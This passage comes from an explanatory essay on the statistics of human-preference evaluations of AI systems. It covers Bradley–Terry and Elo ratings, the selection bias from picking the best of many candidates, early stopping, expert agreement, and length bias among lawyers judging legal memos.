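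Some public leaderboards ignore this problem. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French voting site, resampled individual votes and acknowledged that this does not account for users who vote repeatedly. *CoArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents, groups the votes by judge and publishes no interval when it has too few judges. Lee found that grouping Arena votes by prompt made almost no difference, but Arena prompts rarely repeat, so this result may not hold for an expert test that shows each memo to five lawyers.

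The design effect implies that a fixed number of votes is better spread over more tasks than concentrated on fewer, as Riley and colleagues found for translation. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using fewer items with up to 100 ratings each could make results more reproducible. It tested several measures, whereas the design effect applies to a simple average such as the win rate.

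The number of raters also matters. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took account of each rater's habits across items, the best number of ratings per item rose from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. A legal test should therefore use many memos and share them among more than a handful of lawyers.

### Ranking more than two systems

A simple win rate can mislead when systems face different opponents. A model that wins 80% of its comparisons against weak rivals may be worse than one that wins 55% against strong ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena, explains that the site uses the Bradley–Terry model partly for this reason. The model gives each system *i* a strength *βᵢ* and assumes:

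P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*βᵢ* − *βⱼ*))

A program then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, so the organiser can set one system's strength to any value. Comparisons have to connect all the systems, directly or through other systems, because otherwise the votes contain no information about how separate groups compare.

Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

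rating = 1000 + 400*β* / ln 10

The starting value of 1000 is arbitrary. If one system beats another with probability *p*, the gap between their ratings is:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 147 Elo points, a 60% win rate to a gap of about 70, and a 55% win rate to a gap of about 35. Harvey's *How We Use ELO Scores to Build Better Legal AI* reports that users find a system clearly better when it leads by around 150 to 200 points, while smaller gaps tend to make little practical difference to customers.

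In one test, Harvey's tool for searching US company filings had a rating of 1500, and three other AI systems scored between 1488 and 1499. Harvey sensibly treated all four as tied, because even the largest gap, 12 points, corresponds to a win rate of just under 52% and would take thousands of votes to confirm.

Harvey's tables also show how often lawyers prefer one system to another. Harvey seems to have calculated these percentages from the Elo ratings rather than from a separate count of direct wins, because they match the Elo formula to within rounding. For example, a gap of 167 points appears beside a preference rate of 72.34%, which is what the formula gives. The tables include no confidence intervals.

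For example, suppose lawyers prefer system A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B to C in 70 of 100, and nobody compares A with C. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 for A over B and 70/30 = 2.33 for B over C. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies them to get odds of 3.5 for A over C, a predicted win rate of 78%.

### Circular preferences

That prediction can fail. Suppose the company now compares A with C 100 times, and C wins 60. The preferences are circular: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No single ranking can match all three results. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the 300 votes gives:

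| Comparison | Actual result | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60% | A wins 47% |
| B against C | B wins 70% | B wins 57% |
| A against C | A wins 40% | A wins 53% |

B has the highest rating, 23 points above A, even though the lawyers preferred A to B. Anyone choosing between those two should look at the direct comparison as well as the ratings.

A group can have circular preferences even if each member is consistent. Suppose a third of the lawyers rank the systems A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. An apparent cycle may also be due to chance, especially in a small test.

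When preferences are circular, the ranking also depends on how often each pair meets. If the company ran only 10 comparisons between A and C, and C still won 60% of them, A would come first, 47 points ahead of B, even though the lawyers' preferences were the same. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that choosing pairs differently can change the ranking even with unlimited votes. With only a few systems, an organiser can reduce this problem by comparing every pair equally often on the same tasks.

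The standard model also treats all judges as equally good at telling outputs apart. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge *k* a sensitivity *γₖ* that multiplies the difference in strength between the two systems. A judge with a *γₖ* near zero chooses almost at random.

In simulations where judges differed in this way, the standard model's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. More votes made this worse because the intervals narrowed around estimates that remained biased. Xu and colleagues developed their model for AI judges and simulated data that fit it, so the size of the problem may be different for experts. A high *γₖ* shows only that a judge's choices closely fit the overall ranking, and the choices of someone with good but unusual judgment might not.

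### Picking the best of many candidates

Companies often test several candidate models and keep the one that scores highest. That score is likely to overstate the model's quality, because the best result usually reflects some luck as well.

Suppose the legal software company tests ten new prompts, each in 100 separate comparisons with its current prompt. If all ten are only as good as the current prompt, each has a true win rate of 50%, measured with a standard error of five points. The highest of the ten measured win rates will still average about 58%, and there is roughly a 22% chance that at least one prompt will look significantly better.

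*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined the same problem on Arena, where some developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. The researchers also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Both scores had margins of around 20 points, so the gap is unsurprising. But a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places.

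The study also simulated much larger gains from private testing. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the company that runs the site, replied that these gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It argued that the real bias soon disappears because a published model keeps receiving new votes. This defence is reasonable for a site with constant traffic, although it depends on how much weight the later votes carry. An expert panel usually stops once it has chosen a winner, so the winner's score stays inflated.

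The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new tasks, preferably with new experts, and report only that result. Organisers can also correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes Holm's method for doing this. With ten comparisons, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05/10, the next no higher than 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. This limits false claims that a candidate is better, but it doesn't correct the winning score.

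Harvey's researchers tested several versions of Vault, its tool for reviewing large sets of documents. Of the four versions Harvey lists, the best was rated 103 points above the existing system, which implies a win rate of 64%. Part of that lead may come from picking the best of several versions. Only 62% of its citations were valid, compared with 92% for the existing system, so its rating alone would have been a poor reason to adopt it.

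### Checking the result early

Expert votes arrive slowly, so organisers may want to check the result each week and stop as soon as one system is significantly ahead. Each extra check increases the chance of wrongly declaring a winner. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% significance level, that chance rises to about 14%.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models on a shared benchmark and checked the ranking 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the runs.

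One solution is to schedule the checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each. With five checks, the Pocock design keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5% by using a significance threshold of about 1.6% at each check.

Anytime-valid tests let the organiser check the result after every vote. They work like a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets a fixed share of their money, *λ*, on the new model in each comparison. A win multiplies the money by 1 + *λ* and a loss by 1 − *λ*. If the new model is no better than the old one, the bets are at best fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The organiser can therefore declare the new model better as soon as the gambler has $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false positive.

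If the new model's true win rate is 70%, a gambler who stakes 40% of their money on each vote will reach $20 after roughly 40 votes on average. If the win rate is 55% and the gambler stakes 10%, reaching $20 takes roughly 600 votes. Those are the best stakes for each win rate, but nobody knows the win rate in advance, so Khosravi and Huo average the winnings of five gamblers with different stakes. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, also notes that early stopping saves little when two models are close.

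Repeated votes on the same task can make the game unfair. After one lawyer prefers the new model's memo, the next lawyer to see the same pair is more likely to agree, so the gambler could profit even if the models were equally good overall. The organiser can prevent this by making one bet per task, based on the average of that task's votes.

### When a few votes decide the ranking

Even a large set of votes can leave first place in doubt. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small groups of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings to check whether the ranking had changed.

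| Leaderboard (human votes) | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. In those votes, the version that had been second lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such a loss lowers a language model's rating more than a loss to an equal rival would, because the Bradley–Terry model treats it as very unlikely.

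Arena also publishes rankings that account for uncertainty by letting models share a place when their confidence intervals overlap. These rankings were more robust, but removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena.

These results are for a worst case. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes at random, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and on the other leaderboards it never changed. The two GPT-4 versions must have been almost level for two votes to separate them, so a user would have lost little by choosing either.

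Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. The expert judges may be only part of the reason. MT-bench has just six models, and its ranking was also fairly robust when an AI judged the answers, with 40 of 2,400 votes needed to change the top model.

An organiser can run the same check on an expert test. With two systems and no ties, it takes only subtraction. A model that leads by 105 votes to 95 loses its lead if ten of its votes are removed. The organiser can then ask the experts about the most influential votes to look for accidental clicks or misunderstood instructions, while keeping to the exclusion rules set before the test.

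## How far experts agree with one another

Two lawyers who compare the same pair of memos won't always choose the same one. The more often they differ, the more votes a company needs to find the better model, and the more the result depends on which lawyers it hired.

GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, provides one of the broadest measurements of expert agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 70.8% of the time. Two people voting at random would agree about half the time, so the figure is hard to interpret without that baseline.

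### Raw agreement and chance

The 70.8% is raw agreement, with no adjustment for chance. To include ties, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each vote a score *H*: 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Then:

agreement = mean of (1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|)

Two identical verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie against a win or loss as 0.5.

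Now imagine two experts who vote without reading anything. Each prefers the model with probability *w*, prefers the human with probability *l* and declares a tie with probability *t*. They would still agree at this rate:

chance agreement = *w*² + *l*² + *t*² + *t*(*w* + *l*)

Cohen's kappa measures how far the experts improve on this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

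A kappa of 0 means that they agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree. The same 70.8% gives very different values depending on how often the model wins:

| Model wins / ties / loses | Chance agreement | Kappa at 70.8% observed |
|---|---|---|
| 45% / 10% / 45% | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 20% / 10% / 70% | 0.63 | 0.21 |

The second row could describe a weak model that usually loses to the professional. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for less capable models. They attribute this to experts more easily telling these models' work from a human's and seldom preferring it. Some of the extra agreement is therefore real, because the choice is easier, but some follows automatically from the model losing most comparisons.

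They did not report kappa or similar coefficients, which they considered less suitable for ordered scores such as 0, 0.5 and 1. However, weighted kappa handles ordered scores and would have made agreement easier to compare between models.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found similar agreement in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with at least three people per pair. Raw agreement was 71.4%, compared with about 50% expected by chance, since each person had to choose one report. Kappa was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts. Lv and colleagues kept only the best two reports for each question, so a test with wider gaps in quality would probably show more agreement.

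Raw agreement can be high by chance when nearly all the verdicts are the same. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents on freelance projects, reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a reasonable client would accept the work, but almost all of the work failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94.2% of the time. When the evaluators had to choose between two AI deliverables or call a tie, agreement fell to 56.9%. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were between a tie and a narrow win.

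### Why experts agree more on errors than on winners

Arroyo Gallego and colleagues measured how far two raters agreed on the 120 PresenceBench pairs that both had judged. The agreement coefficient was 0.959 for correctness and 0.884 for how well an answer suited the user's state, but only 0.551 for which answer was better.

They used Gwet's AC2, which adjusts for chance differently from kappa. The choice matters when most verdicts are the same, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) show in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. In that study, scientists judged individual criticisms from reviews of research papers. Their verdicts about correctness matched on 85.8% of 908 criticisms. Cohen's kappa was 0.28, but Gwet's AC1, which is related to AC2, was 0.82. The two differ because kappa implies chance agreement of about 80%, and AC1 about 21%.

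PresenceBench's correctness scores were similarly lopsided. Without information about the user's state, the four models averaged between 4.84 and 5 out of 5. The 0.959 agreement therefore mainly reflects how few errors both raters found. Picking out the same errors from many bad answers would have been stronger evidence that they agree.

Still, experts seem likely to agree more on errors than on which answer is better. A lawyer who doubts a memo's notice period can look it up in the contract, and a second lawyer can check the same clause. To choose the better memo, the lawyers must also weigh a missing caveat against a clearer structure, and they can't look that up. If both memos are correct, the choice may depend entirely on such trade-offs. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues think close contests like these may explain the low agreement they found on the winner.

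In *MATRI* (2026), three medical professionals rated a maternal health assistant's answers. The average weighted kappa between them was 0.45 for correctness but only 0.14 for the quality of communication. These values are imprecise because the study covered just 59 answers, but the raters agreed more on correctness, as expected.

An organiser should therefore report agreement on the winner separately, as that is the verdict that decides which model the company adopts.

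### What disagreement costs in extra votes

Disagreement pulls the win rate towards 50%, and a simple calculation shows roughly how many extra votes this costs.

Suppose every pair of memos has one right verdict, and each expert reaches it with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

With agreement of 71%, *a* is about 0.82, so each vote matches the right verdict about 82% of the time.

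Now suppose the new model's memo really is better on 60% of tasks. It gets a vote when it is better and the expert is right, or when it is worse and the expert is wrong:

observed win rate = 0.6*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*) = 56.5%

With perfect experts, the company would need 194 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the better model. At 56.5%, it needs about 465.

| Agreement between experts | Votes matching the right verdict | Observed win rate | Comparisons needed |
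|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 194 |
| 90% | 95% | 58.9% | about 245 |
| 80% | 89% | 57.7% | about 325 |
| 71% | 82% | 56.5% | about 465 |
| 60% | 72% | 54.5% | about 980 |

The calculation assumes, among other things, that every task is equally hard to judge. But the experts might always judge 42% of tasks correctly and merely guess on the other 58%. They would still agree 71% of the time, but only 71% of their votes would be right. If the new model's memo were better on 60% of each kind of task, the company would then need about 1,110 comparisons.

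Experts' errors may also be correlated. Yang and colleagues warn that judges can converge on surface features that have little to do with quality. Agreement then overstates how often the experts are right, and collecting more votes won't remove their shared errors.

GDPval's figure also counts ties, while the calculation assumes that experts always choose a side. Giving half credit for a tie against a win doesn't distort the figure, because an expert who broke the tie with a coin toss would match the other expert half the time. But two ties inflate it, because they count as full agreement when two coin tosses would match only half the time. If each expert declared ties in 10% of cases, and always in the same cases, breaking those ties by coin toss would lower agreement to 66%, and the company would need about 610 comparisons.

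Most importantly, the calculation assumes there is a right verdict. If half the lawyers want short memos and half want exhaustive ones, neither group is wrong.

### Whether the format changes agreement

Controlled studies give only limited support to the idea that people judge more consistently when they compare two outputs side by side.

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song and colleagues asked professional translators to judge the same translations in three formats, with the same three translators judging each passage in every format. The researchers converted the judgements into "A is better", "B is better" or "equal" and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

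| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose between two translations, without marking errors | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing between outputs shown side by side barely increased agreement. Marking errors side by side increased it more, especially in German, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that neither format significantly increased agreement among experts. They had chosen to compare systems of similar quality, which probably kept agreement low throughout.

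They suggest that marking errors makes the reasons for a decision clearer, whereas a translator who only has to choose must weigh accuracy and style at the same time. In the side-by-side formats, agreement was highest for the shortest passages, so it may be lower for legal memos, which are much longer than any of these passages.

Despite this disagreement, the three formats ranked whole systems almost identically. They put every pair of Chinese-to-English systems in the same order and differed on only one German pair, for which the simple choice showed no significant difference. Random errors in single verdicts largely cancel out over hundreds of judgements, so a test can rank two systems reliably even if experts often disagree about individual outputs.

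Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared scoring with choosing more directly. They had 33 graduate students, who were not subject experts, judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two students judging each pair. Each student scored the answers out of five and, at another time, chose between them. The two students gave the same preference 59% of the time when choosing (weighted kappa 0.40) and 54% when the researchers worked out the preference from their scores (weighted kappa 0.38).

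The pairs that caused strong disagreement in the two formats overlapped by only about 25%. An organiser who drops "ambiguous" tasks after a trial with scores may therefore keep many that will be ambiguous in the preference test.

### Experts and non-experts

Non-experts can be much less consistent than experts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 people with training from creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compared short literary passages by human writers and AI models. Each person had to choose one passage without knowing who had written what.

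| | Trained writers (kappa) | General readers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted AI | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Match to the author's style, prompted AI | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Writing quality, AI trained on the author's books | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Match to the author's style, AI trained on the author's books | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The two groups also differed in their preferences. When the models worked from instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers tended to think the AI passages were better written. When the researchers trained a model on each author's books, both groups preferred the AI's writing, with general readers choosing it for quality about 70% of the time and trained writers 58%.

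The trained writers' dislike of recognisable AI clichés may explain some of their agreement, but not all of it. In the first comparison, they were less likely to choose passages that an AI detector had flagged. But they agreed even more about the quality of passages from the models trained on authors' books, and the detector flagged only 3% of those. Similar courses may also have given the writers similar tastes.

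Other work also suggests that experts and general readers look for different things. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) grouped readers by the features that predicted their preferences. One group, mostly general readers, favoured accessible text with rich language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how a story developed its themes and to its expressive style. AI judges may also agree more with non-experts than with experts, as Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) found for ratings on a scale in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*

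A company that uses general readers instead of lawyers as judges may therefore choose a different model, and collecting more votes would only make it more confident in that choice. For a legal memo, the lawyers' preference is usually what matters. A publisher choosing a model to write popular fiction might reasonably care more about what general readers prefer.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

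Suppose 60% of lawyers vote for model A's memo and 40% for model B's. The split alone doesn't show whether they disagree about what makes a good memo or all want the same thing and find the choice difficult.

The organiser can investigate by asking the same lawyers to vote again. Lawyers would always repeat their first verdict if the split came entirely from stable tastes, but only 52% of the time if each vote were a random draw with a 60% chance of favouring A. *SciArena* (2025), a site where researchers compare AI answers about scientific literature, had experts judge some of their examples again after at least two weeks. A second expert in a closely related field also judged each example. The original experts' preferences remained stable, so momentary whims are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between experts.

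Dsouza and Kovatchev's students were less consistent. Each student's preferences in the two formats matched only 60% of the time, about as often as two students agreed when choosing. The change of format may explain some of this inconsistency, but it suggests that carelessness or indecision caused much of the disagreement between students.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that differences between experts last. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to mental health prompts on eight qualities, after spending 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. Their reliability was still poor. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. It was only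 0.20 for correctness, so experts don't always agree on what counts as an error when that is itself a clinical judgement.

The psychiatrists disagreed in a consistent way. When rating whether a chatbot made its limits clear, the third gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where the first gave a 4 out of 5. In interviews, the first said they mainly looked for possible harm and accepted a suggestion to seek professional help. The third gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI. The second cared most about whether a response would encourage someone to get help.

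Jafari and colleagues conclude that a larger panel would not resolve such differences. The evidence of stable standards is convincing, but three people are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists. A side-by-side test would also remove some of the disagreement, since differences in strictness matter less there. A developer could settle the dispute about reminders by stating in its chatbot's instructions whether to give them.

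### What more raters and discussion can do

If experts disagree because they make independent mistakes, adding raters quickly improves the verdict on each task. When each expert is right 82% of the time, a majority of three is right about 92% of the time and a majority of five about 96%. In the earlier example, using three experts per task would reduce the number of tasks from 465 to 278 but require 834 votes in total, so it only makes sense if suitable tasks are harder to find than expert time.

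For average ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the gain from using *k* raters when one rater's reliability is *r*:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In Jafari and colleagues' study, the reliability of one psychiatrist's ratings across all eight qualities was 0.27, and the reliability of the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings was 0.53. Reaching 0.8 would take about 11 psychiatrists across all eight qualities, and 42 for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits.

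Averaging ratings across a larger panel can make them much more reliable. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions. On most criteria, a single expert's reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26, while the panel average's was 0.79 to 0.84. On one criterion, the average's reliability was only 0.30, because averaging helps little when experts' ratings have almost nothing in common.

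If experts have different tastes, a larger panel measures the split more accurately but doesn't remove it. Two panels of 42 psychiatrists might give a chatbot nearly the same average score even if half of each panel thought it was fine and half thought it was unacceptable. A law firm whose lawyers are split like this needs to know how many hold each view, and should look at each group's votes separately.

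Discussion can correct mistakes. A lawyer who overlooked the notice period may change their vote when a colleague points it out. When the dispute is about taste, discussion may help the lawyers understand each other. But it can also lead junior lawyers to defer to a partner, which raises agreement even though nobody has learned anything new about the memos.

Even when a panel reaches a decision, another panel may disagree with it. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. According to Kim and colleagues, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. The committees still agreed more often than they would have by chance. If each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, the second would have rejected three-quarters of the first one's choices.

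Experts should vote independently before they discuss the answers, then vote again afterwards, and the organiser should keep both sets of votes. If experts switch because someone found an error, the later vote is better evidence. If they still disagree about length or tone, the company can specify the style it wants and repeat the comparison, or let customers choose between styles.

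## Whether experts' preference deserves to be called ground truth

Agreement between experts is evidence that their votes are reliable. A team that treats those votes as ground truth also assumes they are valid, meaning that the votes reflect the quality of the memos rather than something else lawyers like.

Poor reliability limits validity. If raters are interchangeable, the correlation between one rater's scores and true quality can't exceed, on average, the square root of the scores' reliability:

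validity ≤ √reliability

In Jafari and colleagues' study of mental health chatbots, a single psychiatrist's ratings had a reliability of 0.27, so their correlation with true quality could be at most about 0.52. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the reliability to 0.53 and the limit to 0.73. Even highly reliable ratings may not measure quality. If every psychiatrist gave longer responses higher marks, their ratings would be perfectly reliable but useless wherever length was unrelated to quality.

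### Preference, correctness and benefit

When a lawyer compares two memos on whether a client may end a supply contract early, the vote records which one the lawyer prefers. The preferred memo may still misstate the notice period or fail to benefit the client, for example if following its advice gets the client sued for leaving the contract.

These usually go together, because lawyers dislike legal errors and legal errors hurt clients. They diverge when the lawyer misses an error or when something else about the memo outweighs it. Wu and Aji (2023) found in *Style Over Substance* that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. They proposed rating each aspect of an answer separately instead of asking for a single verdict. They reported that this significantly improved evaluations by AI judges, especially on factual accuracy,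 but not those by crowd workers. A separate question about accuracy may not help someone who can't check the facts.

Lawyers can check citations, but a preference test doesn't ensure that they do. For example, Harvey's top-rated version of Vault had far fewer valid citations than the existing version.

There are three arguments for calling experts' preference ground truth: experts recognise quality that they can't list in advance, no independent answer key exists, and the buyer's judgement is what counts. Each is partly true, and together they support the narrower claim that expert preference is the best available standard for aspects of quality that nobody can check separately.

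### Whether an independent key exists

Yang and colleagues, who compared preferences with rubrics in JudgmentBench, explain that legal quality is hard to check independently because every way of judging a memo is itself a definition of quality. This means nobody can use lawyers' preferences to prove that those preferences are right.

Results in court are an imperfect independent standard for judging briefs, because they also depend on the facts of the case and on how clearly the law favours one side. If a researcher showed lawyers two briefs and asked which one won its case, lawyers who were good at picking the winners might be recognising strong cases instead of strong briefs.

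Some parts of the work, though, have right answers that can be checked. A quoted clause can be looked up in the contract, and a cited case in the court records. If a lawyer prefers a memo that cites an invented case, the vote is no evidence that the case exists, so a company should check such facts separately.

The organiser can test the expert lawyers by planting an error in one of two otherwise identical memos and counting how often they choose the sound one. If they miss most of the planted errors, their other votes are weak evidence of correctness too.

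Planted errors can't show whether lawyers recognise good judgement, sensible emphasis or a persuasive argument. To test those, Yang and colleagues deliberately produced drafts of different quality and checked whether the lawyers ranked them as intended.

### Whether lawyers recognise quality on sight

Researchers at Stanford University, Harvey and Snorkel AI, which supplies expert-labelled data, published JudgmentBench in May 2026. For each of 30 legal tasks, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write drafts at three levels, labelled intermediate, good and excellent. The instructions to the model raised or lowered six qualities together: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed the drafts and found the differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers.

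The 51 lawyers alternated between two methods. On one task a lawyer compared three drafts in pairs, and on the next they scored three drafts against the rubric Harvey's experts had written for it. This produced 1,530 preferences and 1,539 rubric scores.

| | Preference | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
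| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Yang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation by pooling all the judgements on a task, ranking the three levels and comparing the result with the intended order. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0.5 means two neighbouring levels have swapped places. The table gives the average across the 30 tasks.

Pooling explains how the preferences could score 0.908 when a single vote matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time. About 17 lawyers voted on each pair of levels for each task. If each vote independently has a 66.9% chance of being right, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. The actual results were close to this, with the pooled votes putting good above intermediate on 93% of tasks, excellent above good on 83%, and excellent above intermediate on 97%.

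Pooling can't correct a tendency that the lawyers share, however, such as favouring drafts that look thorough.

The rubrics did badly partly because they rarely distinguished between the drafts. When Yang and colleagues compared two drafts on a single criterion, both got the same score about three-quarters of the time. Different rubrics might have done better, so this is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

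Each lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. The lawyers usually saw different drafts written to the same levels, so this figure isn't comparable with GDPval's 70.8%, which measures agreement about the same deliverable.

If experts recognise quality because of their experience, the most experienced lawyers should have done best. They did worst:

| Years of experience | Lawyers | Preferences that matched the intended order |
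|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% |
| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% |

The groups are small, so the low figure for the most senior lawyers may be due to chance. If it isn't, either long experience doesn't help lawyers recognise quality, or the intended order isn't the one senior lawyers care about. For instance, a partner might prefer a shorter draft that covers only the points the client needs.

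The intended order may also be wrong because a model told to write an excellent memo won't always write a better one. When GPT-5.4 compared the drafts, it preferred excellent to good in 69 of 100 pairs and good to intermediate in 67 of 100. Some other ways of creating the levels, such as using models of different sizes, led to agreement of up to 90%, but Yang and colleagues chose a harder version so that the comparisons wouldn't be trivial. If the intended order was wrong for one pair in five, independently of the lawyers' own mistakes, lawyers who matched it 66.9% of the time would have been right about 78% of the time.

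The six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preference may have a smaller advantage over rubrics with such drafts. They also can't rule out that the instructions left stylistic traces that lawyers could notice without engaging with the law.

### How much of the preference was for length

The draft meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and excellent drafts were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who always picked the longer draft would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did. The lawyers clearly weren't following that rule, but length could still have influenced them.

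Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the lengths. They kept each excellent draft and had the model rewrite the weaker, intermediate draft so that it was longer than the excellent one by as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent draft had 1,500 words and the intermediate one 750, the new intermediate draft would have about 2,250. Twelve of the original lawyers returned and made 300 of these comparisons. The excellent drafts won 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% of the original comparisons.

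A simple model splits the original advantage into two parts. Let *L* be the advantage of being longer, and *Q* the advantage from everything else:

before: 50% + *Q* + *L* = 70.3%

after: 50% + *Q* − *L* = 43.7%

This gives an *L* of 13.3 percentage points and a *Q* of 7.0. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the advantage above chance, with a wide confidence interval of 44% to 94%. The model assumes that being longer helps an excellent draft exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

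Under this model, the excellent draft would win about 57% of the time if both drafts were equally long. Detecting such a weak preference takes about 400 independent comparisons, while 66 are enough to detect a win rate of 66.9%. The 57% is also not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, though the two figures come from different sets of comparisons.

Yang and colleagues reply that a preference for length isn't necessarily a bias, because good legal work often has to cover edge cases and explain its reasoning. The new drafts may also have contained useful analysis that the short ones lacked, which would have given the lawyers good reason to change their votes. This is plausible, but it would mean that some drafts labelled "intermediate" had become better than the excellent ones, so the labels were no longer a reliable guide to quality.

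The lawyers' speed makes shortcuts more likely. At the median pace, the three comparisons for a task took about six minutes, including the time needed to read the three drafts. Yang and colleagues accept that some of the time saved may come from habits such as favouring longer drafts. GDPval's graders spent more than an hour on a comparison.

An organiser can limit the problem by asking each system for memos of similar length, if customers would use the systems that way. Otherwise, the organiser should at least report how often the longer memo won.

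### Adjusting public votes for style

Length affects public votes as well. Users of Chatbot Arena wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. In response, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model that the site uses for its ratings. For length alone, the new model is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*₁ − *β*₂ + *γz*))

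*z* = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the strengths of the two models, and *γ* measures how strongly length affects the vote. Dividing by the combined length makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens (the word fragments that language models process) give a *z* of about 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but about 0.33 when they have 20 and 40.

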